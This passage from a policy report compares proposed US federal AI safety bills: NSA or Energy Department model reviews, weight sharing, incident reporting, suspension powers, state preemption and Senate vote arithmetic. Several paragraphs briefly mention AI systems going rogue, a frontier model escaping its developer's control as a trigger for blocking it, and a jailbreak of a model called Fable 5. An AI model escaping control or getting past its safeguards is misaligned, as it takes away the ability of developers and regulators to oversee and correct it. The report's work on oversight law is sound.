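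| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Keep the ability to shut systems down and report incidents | Shutdown order from Homeland Security | In a House committee, November |

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It comes closest to making the June framework compulsory. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and would check whether it could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. MeriTalk reports that a developer could release its model anyway if the government missed the deadline. This would protect companies from delays, but a future administration could weaken the reviews by not hiring enough people to finish them on time.

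A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require more. Developers would have to give the NSA their models' weights, and those that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Having the weights would let the NSA test a model without relying on the company's servers, but it would also create another copy for foreign spies to steal. The bill covers models that someone "could" modify to perform well at seriously dangerous tasks (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). That might include many models, while the June order covers only those with strong cyber capabilities. Incident reporting would remain voluntary under the bill, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

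Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) would give the evaluations to the Energy Department instead. CircleID's *US Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems* describes their Risk Evaluation Act as a response to the danger that AI systems could go rogue or be exploited by hostile actors. They were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

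Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act, relies more on private auditors than on government testers. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the draft, according to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill text from Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, while California requires an injury. The Hugging Face breach would therefore be much more likely to qualify than under California's law. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

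The sponsors disagree about state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties on the subjects it covers. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If federal law sets only a minimum, New York could keep its own requirements wherever they are stricter. Companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which is what many of them most want Congress to prevent.

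Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or badly injuring over 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend the model. On Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak, the June order would almost certainly have failed this test. The company benefits from such a strict test, but requiring a judge's approval would also provide the independent review that was missing in June. Congress could keep that requirement while lowering the thresholds.

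Senate negotiators considered a broader compromise in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

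In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Some Republican support is possible. Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.
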